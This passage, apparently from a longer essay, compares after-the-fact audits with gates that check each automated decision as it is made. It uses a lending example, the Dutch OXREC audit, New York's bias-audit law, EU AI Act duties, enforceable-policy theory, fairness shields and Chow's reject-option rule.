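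A sample can also contain no violations even though other loans broke the rules. If 1% of the loans broke the purpose rule, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Auditors who find no violations in 300 files can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 200 loans that broke the rule.

Auditors often compare groups using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the quarter described earlier, the lender approved 60% of one group and 49% of the other, so the ratio is 0.82. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The lender would pass that test but break its own rule against a gap of more than 10 percentage points, so it needs to choose the measure before it sees the results.

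If approved borrowers in one group default less often than those in another, the lender may be holding the group with the lower default rate to a stricter standard. The difference in rates doesn't prove this, since that group may simply include more very safe borrowers. An auditor should therefore mainly compare borrowers whose scores were just above the approval threshold.

The auditor also has to decide how much of the process to examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's audit rules for hiring software don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it. The classifier might treat both groups alike while the lender's officers reject more of the second group's referred cases. An audit of the classifier alone would miss this. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes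 criteria for governance and risk assessment as well as group statistics.

After a finding, the lender should trace the cause, correct the model, software or policy, and rerun the corrected check over the whole log to find every other affected applicant. It can then compensate people, reopen refusals and, where someone was at fault, impose a penalty. A second audit tests whether the correction worked.

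### What an audit can see that a gate cannot

When the lender approves a loan, nobody knows whether the borrower will repay. An audit two years later can compare the prediction with the result, but only for loans the lender made, because declined applicants have no repayment record. To find out whether they would have repaid, the lender would have to approve a small random share of them.

An audit also shows patterns that no single file contains, such as a gap in approval rates between groups over a quarter. Some systems try to keep approval rates within limits as they operate, but auditors can only determine whether a quarter's rates complied once the record is complete.

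Third, an audit can reveal a mistake in the policy. A lender whose gate always enforces the 40% debt limit has no loans at 43%, so it has no evidence about whether those borrowers repay. Suppose a lender that only audits finds 400 loans above the limit, and they defaulted no more often than loans just below it. That would suggest the limit turns away good borrowers. A lender with a gate could get the same evidence by exempting a small random group from the limit, but it would have to plan that in advance.

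### An audit of a reoffending predictor

The Dutch probation service uses an algorithm called OXREC to predict whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. Probation staff consider the resulting risk category when they advise prosecutors and judges. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OXREC and three other risk tools between January and October 2025 and reported its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. The inspectorate studied documents, analysed data, interviewed staff and ran computer simulations of OXREC.

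The inspectorate found three defects in the software, which meant OXREC had made no correct predictions since the service adopted it in 2018. One problem, according to the press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), was that formulas had been swapped. From the simulations, the inspectorate estimated that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different, usually higher, risk category if the software had worked as intended. It didn't investigate how far the wrong categories changed the service's advice or the courts' decisions, so how much harm they did is unknown.

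A gate that checked only whether each case had a valid risk category from the approved tool would have passed all of these results. A gate that recalculated every score from the original formula could have caught the error, but its designers would have needed a reason to distrust the software. The audit found the error by comparing the software with its specification, but nobody made that comparison for about seven years, which is a serious argument against relying on audits alone.

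The audit also found that OXREC's use of a neighbourhood score and income could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. In 2020, a law professor had warned of ethnic profiling, but the service decided there was no discrimination and took no action. The other three tools, which predict reoffending by male sex offenders, had no software defects. But nobody had validated two of them on a Dutch population, and the validation of the third used data from 1995 to 2002.

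The inspectorate told the service's directors of its first findings in July 2025, and they began to correct the software, write the missing privacy assessments and improve governance. The inspectorate said it would be logical to suspend OXREC if the service couldn't fix it soon, but acknowledged the service's view that this would badly disrupt its work. It also asked for a progress report every six months. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government wrote that the service was acting on all the recommendations and looking for discriminatory elements in OXREC.

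### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software. The law covers only some of this software, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether theirs counts, so the 2% isn't a compliance rate.

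Most of the audits reported no impact ratio below 0.8. But many applicants hadn't stated their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that including them could often have brought a ratio below that level. Suppose the lender, which published a ratio of 0.82, had also declined 100 applicants who gave no group. The ratio with them included would be 0.68 if they all belonged to the second group and 0.90 if they all belonged to the first.

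For tools that score candidates, the law requires auditors to measure the share of each group that scores above the median. That may be a poor guide if the employer interviews only the top few per cent. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow a tool over time.

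Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

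An audit's value depends heavily on the auditor's access and on whether anyone enforces the result. The Dutch inspectors could examine the software, the data and the staff, while the New York audits mostly produced tables of ratios.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act will require both logs and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit assessment. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the fields with the earlier date.

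A high-risk system already in use on that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. But public authorities must make even their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, and the Dutch inspectorate expects the Act to apply to OXREC from 2030.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A lender would have to work out for itself which events to record.

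Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for an audit of loan repayment, because many defaults happen later. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Organisations must also monitor the system, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create more than a reasonable and acceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A financial institution can meet the monitoring duty by following its existing rules on internal governance.

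Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, a person doesn't have to approve each decision, so a lender could comply by supervising the classifier and stepping in when necessary. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

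In the US, New York City already requires audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### The economics of checking later

An audit can cost less than a check in advance because the auditor can wait for signs of trouble. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) make this argument in *Regulating Algorithms*, using a model of a lender and a regulator. The early check in their model is an inspection of the whole algorithm before deployment rather than a check on each loan, but the argument about cost is useful for both.

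The lender chooses between a risky lending rule, which gives credit to many people, and a conservative one. It always earns more from the risky rule, 6 rather than 4 in a stable economy and 2 rather than 1 in an unstable one. The regulator values the risky rule at 5 in a stable economy but −1 in an unstable one, and the conservative rule at 2 in either. A quarter of the time, the lender's training data show that the economy is certain to be unstable. Otherwise, the chance of stability is two-thirds. The regulator therefore wants the conservative rule only when the data show that instability is certain. Inspecting the algorithm and its training data costs the regulator c.

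| Regime | Lender's choice | Regulator's expected payoff | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky rule | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before deployment | Conservative when warned | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Conservative when warned | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

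The last regime is cheaper because the regulator inspects only after a bad outcome, which a lender that follows the rules has only a quarter of the time. If c is 1, inspecting first gives the regulator 1.75, which is worse than no regulation, while inspecting later gives 2.5. The lender makes the same choices under both regimes, so inspecting later does no extra harm in this model. Inspecting first wouldn't prevent the economy from turning bad despite encouraging data.

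The heavy penalty does worse because it punishes lenders for bad luck. A lender that risks losing everything whenever the economy worsens will avoid the risky rule even when the data support it. Gillis and colleagues conclude that even when outcomes trigger an audit, the auditor should judge the lender on what it could have known when it made its choice. The auditor therefore needs a record of the model and data from that time.

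Deterrence also depends on the chance of an inspection, which the model sets at 100% after a bad outcome. In the model, a lender that ignores the warning earns 2 without an inspection and −6 with one, compared with 1 for complying. The regulator would have to follow up more than one in eight bad outcomes to make compliance worthwhile. If the heaviest penalty only took away the lender's profit, the regulator would have to follow up more than half. An agency that finds one possible violation where state auditors find 17 may not follow up even one in eight.

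### Harm that an audit cannot undo

The obvious objection is that an audit comes too late for the person harmed. One reader of Schneier's post pointed out that nobody can undo a data leak, and a janitor with access to valuable files might have left the country with them before the audit. Advocates of auditing reply that checking beforehand protects one decision at a time, while one audit finding can improve every later decision. They add that the prospect of an audit can discourage violations.

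The reply is strongest when many violations have the same cause. In the earlier test, 0.2% of applications ended in an approval above the debt limit, which would be 100 approvals in a year with 50,000 applications. If an audit at the end of the first quarter finds the cause and the lender fixes it at once, about 25 of these approvals take effect instead of 100. If the audit takes seven years, as the OXREC audit did, the same rate would produce 700. Frequent audits therefore matter a great deal, but only an experiment that runs a gate and an audit on the same cases can measure the effect of the delay.

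The case for auditing afterwards is much weaker if the harm is permanent or the person responsible can disappear. The lender can offer easier terms to a borrower who is above the debt limit, and can recover some of the money if she stops paying. It probably can't recover a loan from someone who used a false identity, and a later penalty won't deter a person it can't find. Auditing is a reasonable way to enforce the debt limit, but the identity rule needs a check before the lender pays out the loan.

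## Which policies can be enforced one decision at a time

The lender can enforce its identity rule one application at a time, because a single file shows whether an approval breaks it. Checking the approval-gap rule requires a whole quarter's decisions. Many rules fall between these two. A lender might forbid a second loan within 30 days of the first, promise every applicant an answer within 30 days, or require that a man and a woman with the same finances get the same decision. Computer scientists have worked out which rules of this kind a gate can enforce, and the answer depends mainly on when a violation becomes certain and what the gate can change.

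### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied a very simple gate: a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a step that would break the rules. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Each run of the program complies or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
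2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. A safety property requires that some identifiable bad event, such as an approval without verified identity, never happens, whether or not the event is physically dangerous. The second condition is needed because a program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that later steps will correct it.

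"Every applicant eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long someone has waited, the answer may still come. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade, where a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver but can't make the seller deliver.

Safety properties can cover many decisions. Schneider describes them with a security automaton, a machine that changes state as the program takes steps and rejects any step not allowed in its current state. One of his examples needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", to forbid sending a message after reading a file. The lender could enforce its ban on second loans with one small automaton per customer. A payout moves the automaton from "no recent loan" to "recent loan", where another payout is not allowed, and after 30 days it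 moves back. The gate still decides one application at a time, but it needs a record of earlier ones.

Halting monitors are also easy to combine. Two of them running together enforce both rules, because stopping more runs cannot break a safety property. For the same reason, a lender can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, though this will block some decisions that the original rule allows.

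### Holding decisions back

A halting monitor has to reject a sequence of actions that doesn't comply yet, even if the next action would make it comply. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes an edit automaton, a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions. It can intercept several actions, let the program carry on as though they had happened, and release them once the whole sequence complies.

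Suppose the lender requires a signed cost disclosure for every payout, but the disclosure and the payout instruction can arrive in either order. If the instruction arrives first, a halting monitor has to stop it, whereas an edit automaton can hold it until the disclosure arrives and then release both.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound (its output always complies) and transparent (it leaves compliant runs unchanged). They prove that edit automata can meet both requirements for rules called infinite renewal properties, if software can check the rule on any finite run and doing nothing complies. An endless run complies with such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to a compliant state. These rules include every safety property, as well as rules that a run may break temporarily, such as a requirement to finish every transaction.

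A monitor that holds a program's actions until they satisfy a rule can't enforce every reasonable rule. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It could comply while always opening the next file before closing the last. There would then never be a moment when all its files are closed, and a monitor waiting for that moment would hold the program's actions forever. The lender's promise to answer every applicant eventually has the same problem if new applicants keep arriving before it has answered the earlier ones.

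An edit automaton also can't hold back an action that needs a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which the monitor can't hold back until the reply arrives and then decide whether to send. Actions whose effect depends on when they happen are difficult for a similar reason. In principle, the lender could enforce the approval-gap rule by holding all 1,500 decisions until the quarter ended and then approving five more people in the second group, but the earliest applicants would have waited three months for a loan.

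### Events that a gate can't prevent

A monitor that works by halting the system can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a violation happens at an identifiable moment, but the monitor can't prevent the violation because it can't stop time from passing.

In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this part of the theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe, and compare two rules about time:

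- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this, because it only has to observe the failure and the clock and then block the login.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. A monitor that can only permit actions or terminate the system can't enforce this, because the event that completes the violation is a tick of the clock.

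A monitor that checks each decision before it takes effect can provably enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, an empty record must comply with the rule. Second, software must be able to decide, for any finite record, whether some continuation of it complies. Third, every record that violates the rule must contain an event that the monitor can block and after which no continuation complies.

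The lender's ban on second loans meets these conditions, but its promise of an answer within 30 days doesn't, unless the gate can send an answer itself. The approval-gap rule fails for the same reason as the promise. If the gap is still 14 points on the last evening of the quarter, the end of the quarter, which no gate can prevent, completes the violation. A gate that can only block approvals may even widen the gap if it blocks people from the group with the lower approval rate. To enforce this rule, a gate must be able to change decisions in both directions and must start before the gap is too wide to close.

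### Rules about what would have happened

The approval-gap rule compares only people who applied, so the quarter's record contains everything needed to check it. A rule that compares an applicant with someone who never applied is harder to check, and it doesn't meet Schneider's condition that each run must comply with or violate the policy on its own.

Schneider's example is information flow, or whether a secret value influenced something an outsider can observe. One run gives one secret value and one observation. To know whether the secret mattered, an investigator must also know what the observation would have been if the secret had been different, which is a fact about another run.

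The same difficulty arises if the lender forbids its classifier to let an applicant's sex affect the decision. If the classifier declines a woman, her file doesn't show how it would have treated a man with the same finances. The lender could run the classifier again with only the sex changed and block the decision if the result differs. This can work because the classifier is software and can be rerun, but the gate then uses more information than Schneider's monitor has. The test is also incomplete, because other fields, such as employment history, may reflect the applicant's sex and stay the same in the second run.

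Alternatively, the lender could leave sex out of the classifier's inputs, which is easy to enforce but lets the classifier infer sex from the other fields. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a different rule that is strict enough to ensure that none occurs. Such a rule usually also blocks some harmless behaviour.

### How a fairness shield works

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a gate for the approval-gap rule, called a shield, that can reverse both approvals and refusals. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation, and the cost of changing that recommendation, but not the applicant's income or credit history. The cost can reflect the classifier's confidence, so that it is lower for borderline decisions than for clear ones.

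The lender sets a limit κ on the gap between the two approval rates and a number of decisions T after which the limit applies. If one group has no applicants, the gap counts as zero. Cano and colleagues look for the shield with the lowest expected total cost among those that meet the limit for every possible sequence of applicants.

They find it by working backwards from the last decision. Let v(h) be the lowest expected future cost after a history h of applicants and decisions. When all T decisions are complete:

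v(h) = 0 if the gap is at most κ, and ∞ otherwise

Before that:

v(h) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{ v(h, keep), v(h, change) + c }

Here x is a possible next applicant, described by group, recommendation and cost c, and θ(x) is the probability that this applicant comes next. The shield keeps or changes the recommendation, whichever has the lower cost. Because ending over the limit has infinite cost, the shield never makes a decision after which some sequence of applicants would force it over the limit. If the lender estimates the probabilities badly, the shield may change more decisions than necessary, but it still meets the limit.

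Going through every possible sequence of groups and decisions would be impossible even for 100 applicants, because there are about 10⁶⁰ of them. But the gap depends only on the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each group, so the calculation can treat all histories with the same four counts as one. That leaves about 4.6 million combinations, and Cano and colleagues computed a shield of this size in about a second. For the lender's 1,500 applications a quarter, there would be about 212 billion combinations, so the lender would probably need shorter periods or an approximate method.

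The method also requires knowing T in advance. The lender's quarter ends on a date, not after a certain number of applications, so the lender would have to rewrite the rule to cover, say, every 100 decisions.

### Four applicants by hand

Suppose there are four applicants, two from group a and two from group b, and the groups' approval rates may differ by at most 0.5. The classifier recommends approving both applicants from group a and refusing both from group b, and each change to a decision carries a penalty of 1. With no changes, the approval rates are 100% and 0%, so the gap is 1. Refusing one applicant from group a makes the rates 50% and 0%. Approving one from group b makes them 100% and 50%. Either change reduces the gap to 0.5, so the minimum number of changes is one.

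The shield has to decide on each applicant before the next one arrives. Suppose it treats both groups and both recommendations as equally likely, and the applicants arrive in the order a, a, b, b. It approves the first two. For the second applicant, approval leaves an expected future cost of 0.375, while refusal would bring an immediate cost of 1 and an expected future cost of 0.25.

The third applicant is from group b, and the classifier recommends refusal. The table gives the final gap for each possible decision about the fourth applicant.

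| Fourth applicant and decision | Gap if the third is refused | Gap if the third is approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, approved | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Group a, refused | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Group b, approved | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Group b, refused | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the shield refused the third applicant and the fourth came from group a, neither approving nor refusing the fourth would bring the gap within the limit. The shield therefore has to approve the third applicant, at a cost of 1. Either decision about the fourth is then acceptable, so the shield keeps the classifier's refusal.

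### What certainty costs

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four public datasets: Adult (incomes), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing, with groups that differed by race, gender or age. They trained classifiers with five methods, four of them meant to reduce bias, and simulated 30 runs for each combination, with limits on the gap in approval rates from 0.05 to 0.20. After 100 decisions, the gap exceeded the limit in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one.

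A second test used equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome was favourable, such as borrowers who would repay. After 75 decisions, 65% of cases exceeded the limit without a shield, and none did with one. A lender would struggle to use this measure because the shield needs each applicant's true outcome soon after the decision.

The proof already guarantees the perfect record, so the loss of accuracy is more useful to a lender. The next table shows this loss for classifiers trained with no attempt to reduce bias. The results for the two looser limits come from Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which measures the loss as a percentage of the classifier's accuracy without the shield.

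| Measure, dataset and groups | Loss at limit 0.20 | Loss at limit 0.15 | Loss at limit 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, Adult, gender | 0.60% | 0.57% | 1.90% |
| Approval rates, COMPAS, race | 0.28% | 0.35% | 0.96% |
| Approval rates, German Credit, gender | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.49% |
| Equal opportunity, Adult, gender | 8.95% | 11.54% | 11.73% |
| Equal opportunity, COMPAS, race | 11.06% | 16.83% | 18.93% |
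| Equal opportunity, German Credit, gender | 24.62% | 38.25% | 54.44% |

These losses are small for approval rates, though on Bank Marketing the loss was 5.58% at a limit of 0.15 and 8.73% at 0.10. They are mostly large for equal opportunity, and a shield that removes half of a credit classifier's accuracy is useless to a lender. One likely reason is that the shield has to act before it is clear whether an applicant will count towards the measure, so it must allow for both possibilities.

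A better set-up might reduce the losses. The shields were set up as if the classifier recommended approval half the time, which is far from true for some of these datasets. They also applied the same penalty to every change, so they gave no priority to changing borderline decisions.

A shield that guarantees the limit for every sequence must change some decisions only to guard against very unlikely sequences. Suppose the limit is 0.10 over 20 applicants, and the first 19 all belong to group a. If the last applicant is from group b, that group's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%. To stay within the limit, the shield must already have approved at least 18 of the 19, or at most one. Cano Córdoba considers such sequences rare in most applications, and accepts that guarding against them may make the shields too cautious. Most shielded runs ended well below the limit, which suggests that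 the shields often changed more decisions than they needed to, in hindsight.

### Quarter after quarter

A rule that applies at the end of every quarter to all decisions since the start is harder to enforce, because each quarter's decisions can comply on their own but violate the rule when combined. Suppose the lender approves 1 of 10 applicants from group a and 1 of 90 from group b in the first quarter. In the second, it approves 89 of 90 from group a and 9 of 10 from group b. The gap is about 9 points in each quarter. But over both quarters, the lender has approved 90% of group a and 10% of group b, a gap of 80 points.

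Cano and colleagues tested several shields for this kind of rule over ten periods of 50 decisions. A static shield, which used the same plan in every period, kept the running gap in approval rates within the limit in 95.7% of runs. A dynamic shield, which made a new plan at the start of each period from the record so far, did so in every run. This is not an absolute guarantee, because the proof assumes that enough applicants arrive from both groups. If that assumption fails and a dynamic shield can no longer guarantee compliance, it stops intervening until the next period. The lender's own rule restarts each quarter, so it avoids this problem, but it would permit the 80-point gap.

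### Energy shields

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) offers a guarantee about the long run instead of certainty at fixed dates. Its energy shield compares the current gap with a preferred value. If the classifier's decision would move the gap further from that value, the shield changes the decision with a probability that grows with the gap's distance from it.

They prove that, if each group's approval rate under the classifier stays constant, the gap converges to a chosen target with probability 1. The long-run share of changed decisions is smaller than the difference between the classifier's own gap and the target. If the lender's classifier had a gap of 11 points and the target was 5, the shield would change fewer than 6% of decisions in the long run.

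The short-term guarantee is weaker. After an initial period, the gap stays within a wider tolerated range with high probability, but it may be outside on any given date. The general formula is also too cautious to help a small lender much, and it applies only if the classifier's own gap is already within the tolerated range. Suppose the classifier's gap is 8 points, the tolerated gap is 10, the target is zero, and a third of applicants belong to the smaller group. The formula gives a chance of violation below 5% only after more than 35,000 applications, or nearly six years at 1,500 a quarter. The real chance is probably much lower, and the researchers calculate it directly for the early period.

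In the comparison, each shield processed 500 people for each of 18 combinations of dataset, groups and training method. The tolerated gap was 0.15, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of at most 0.075.

| Shield | Average final gap | Average number of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield produced the smallest gap, although in one combination it finished at 0.095, outside its long-run target. For a lender whose policy only limits the gap, the dynamic shield did better because it stayed within the limit with about a quarter as many changes. An energy shield would suit an organisation that wants approval rates to become nearly equal over time and can tolerate an occasional quarter with a large gap.

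Because the changes are random, an auditor can reproduce them only if the log includes the random numbers that the shield used.

### When the result depends on who came before

A serious objection to any shield of this kind is that an applicant's result can depend on who applied earlier. When the four applicants arrive in the order a, a, b, b, the shield approves both applicants from group a and the first from group b. If the same people arrive in the order b, b, a, a, it refuses both applicants from group b, overturns the next applicant's approval to limit the gap, and approves only the last, so one person gets a loan instead of three.

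Even within one order, the shield approves one applicant from group b and refuses the other, though the two may be identical on paper. A lender would find it hard to justify this to the person it refused. The shield also bases decisions on group membership, so a lender can't use it where the law forbids that.

Cano Córdoba points out that extreme sequences are rare, which partly answers the objection. One early decision has much less influence among hundreds of applicants in a mixed order than among four. But some decisions must still change, and who is affected will depend partly on timing.

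Costs based on the classifier's confidence would help more, because they would steer changes towards borderline cases, where the classifier's recommendation is least reliable. The shield still couldn't compare the current applicant with a more borderline one who applies tomorrow. If the lender held applications for a week and decided them together, it could choose the most borderline cases in the batch, and the order of arrival would matter only between weeks. Energy shields reduce abrupt changes, but the probability that they overturn a decision still depends on earlier applicants.

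Cano and colleagues think a shield could also adjust recommendations before a human expert makes the final decision. The expert could then reject a change that seems unjust, but the guarantee about the gap would no longer hold.

### Combining the shield with the lender's other rules

Halting monitors can run side by side because each one only removes possibilities. A fairness shield, however, may need to approve somebody to keep the gap small. In the example, it approves the third applicant without checking whether she has verified her identity. If the identity gate then blocks the approval, the lender's gap may exceed the limit.

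The shield would have to include the other rules in its planning. If any applicant from group b might turn out to be ineligible, it would have to refuse one of the first two applicants from group a before anyone from group b had applied. A compliant plan always exists, because refusing everyone satisfies all the rules, but the lender might lose far more good loans than in the published experiments, where the shield could approve anyone.

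### How to settle the question for a particular policy

For many rules, a lender can use an algorithm to determine whether a gate can enforce them. The lender lists the events that its systems record, marks the ones that the gate can prevent, and describes the permitted sequences as a finite-state automaton, a machine like Schneider's but with a fixed number of states. Basin and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether a halting monitor can enforce the rule, and they show how to build the monitor if it can. The check can be slow for complicated rules, but it is easy for the ban on second loans, which has few states. They also prove that no algorithm can always give the answer for some richer ways of writing rules, such as those that need an unlimited stack to keep track of unfinished steps.

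This procedure can't apply the purpose rule as written, because no system records "misleading purpose" as an event. The lender would first have to reword the rule, as in the earlier example of paying the roofer directly.

The lender knows that a shield can enforce the approval-gap rule over a fixed number of decisions, but not how many applicants' results the shield would change. It could find out by replaying last year's applications through a shield several hundred times, in a different random order each time, with the identity rule and the debt limit in force. If the shield changed only a few borderline decisions, and nearly everyone got the same result in every order, the lender could reasonably enforce the rule as decisions are made. If many applicants got a loan in some orders but not in others, the lender would do better to decide applications in batches or check the gap at the end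 of the quarter.

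## How much accuracy the check costs

A gate lowers a classifier's accuracy when it changes correct decisions. How often that happens depends on the rule, how well the gate selects cases, and what it does with them.

### Rules that describe the truth and rules that overrule it

Some rules state facts about the world. The stomach is part of the gastrointestinal system, so a scan labelled "stomach" but not "gastrointestinal system" has at least one wrong label. Correcting such a scan to satisfy the rule therefore can't reduce the share of scans whose labels are all correct. The accuracy theorem for self-correcting networks also depends on the rules always permitting the right answer.

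The number of correct individual labels can still fall. If the classifier's only error is labeling a knee scan "stomach", a layer that adds "gastrointestinal system" to match that label introduces a second error.

Other rules can override correct predictions. For example, the debt limit can block an applicant who would have repaid. The lender accepted that loss of accuracy when it set the limit. To measure the loss, the lender has to judge each decision by what the borrower would have done, not by its own policy. An approval is correct if the borrower would repay, and a refusal is correct if the borrower would default.

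### What a changed decision does to accuracy

Suppose a gate changes a share f of all decisions. A share p of those were wrong, and the replacement is right for a share r of the wrong ones. The corrections add fpr to accuracy. The gate also spoils every right decision that it changes, which subtracts f(1 − p). Together:

change in accuracy = f(pr − (1 − p))

The gate leaves accuracy unchanged when p = 1/(1 + r), where p is the share of changed decisions that were originally wrong and r is the share of those that the change corrects. With only two possible decisions, reversing a wrong one always corrects it, so r is 1 and the gate improves accuracy only if more than half of the decisions it changes were wrong. If the replacement for a wrong decision is right only half the time, p must be above two-thirds for accuracy to improve.

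Referral takes cases away from the classifier instead. If its original accuracy is A, the right decisions that remain make up A − f(1 − p) of all cases, and the remaining cases make up 1 − f:

accuracy on the remaining cases = (A − f(1 − p)) / (1 − f)

Let A be the classifier's accuracy on all decisions and p the share of referred decisions that are wrong. Accuracy on the decisions that are not referred is higher than A whenever p is above the classifier's error rate, 1 − A. This holds as long as the gate picks out errors at a higher rate than a random draw would.

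Take 10,000 decisions, of which the classifier gets 9,000 right, and a gate that acts on 500.

| | p = 60% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among the 500 | 300 | 50 |
| Right decisions among the 500 | 200 | 450 |
| Accuracy if the gate reverses all 500 | 91% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the other 9,500 if it refers the 500 | 92.6% | 90% |

The referral figures make the gate look better than it is, because somebody still has to decide the 500 referred cases. If reviewers decide a share h of them correctly, accuracy over all 10,000 cases changes by f(h − (1 − p)) compared with the classifier alone. At p = 60%, reviewers improve on the classifier if they get more than 40% right, and on automatic reversal if they get more than 60% right. At p = 10%, they have to get more than 90% right to improve on the classifier.

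A check can't lower accuracy by more than the share of decisions it changes, even if all of those decisions were right. Fannie Mae's old debt rule stopped about 3–4% of applications that its model had passed, so it could have lowered accuracy by at most about 3–4 percentage points, even if all of those borrowers would have repaid.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some cost a lender more than others. Suppose a default costs $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $500. If a gate reverses 500 approvals and 10% of them would have ended in default (p = 10%), it saves $250,000 by preventing 50 defaults and gives up $225,000 from 450 good loans. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but the lender is $25,000 better off. On these figures, the gate saves the lender money when more than about 9% of the approvals it reverses would have ended in default.

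### Chow's rule for when to refer

A lender that knows what errors and referrals cost can work out which cases to refer. Under the rule C. K. Chow gave in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the lender refers a case when the expected cost of the best automatic decision is higher than the cost of referral. If every error costs the same, this means referring cases where the classifier's highest probability falls below a fixed threshold. For example, if an error costs $1,000 and a referral costs $200, the lender refers any case in which the most probable decision has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

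When wrong approvals and wrong declines have different costs, the rule refers applicants whose chance of repaying, q, falls within a band. Suppose a review costs $300, including the cost of the reviewer's occasional mistakes. Approving an applicant costs 5,000(1 − q) dollars on average, and declining her costs 500q dollars in lost earnings. Both costs are above $300 when q is between 60% and 94%, so the lender refers those applicants, approves anyone above the band and declines anyone below it. If a review cost more than about $455, the lender would never refer anyone, because the average cost of deciding automatically peaks at that amount, when q is about 91%.

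Many organisations can't assign a cost to a referral. They can instead cap the error rate and decide as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the best strategy for either goal has the same form as Chow's. The organisation ranks cases by expected error, decides those below a threshold and refers those above it. It may have to choose at random which cases exactly at the threshold to refer. If the lender's staff can review 500 of every 10,000 files, the lender refers the 500 with the highest expected error.

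Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the referral rate. Suppose lowering the threshold from 80% to 79% releases 100 more cases. If the probabilities are right, 20 or 21 of those cases are errors. Adding up the errors from such steps lets us work out the error rate at any threshold without known outcomes, but the result is only as accurate as the probabilities.

### How close real classifiers come

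Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to decide. Their basic tradeoff is between coverage, the share of cases they decide, and error. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) points out that a limit on errors is not enough without a guarantee about how many cases the system still decides.

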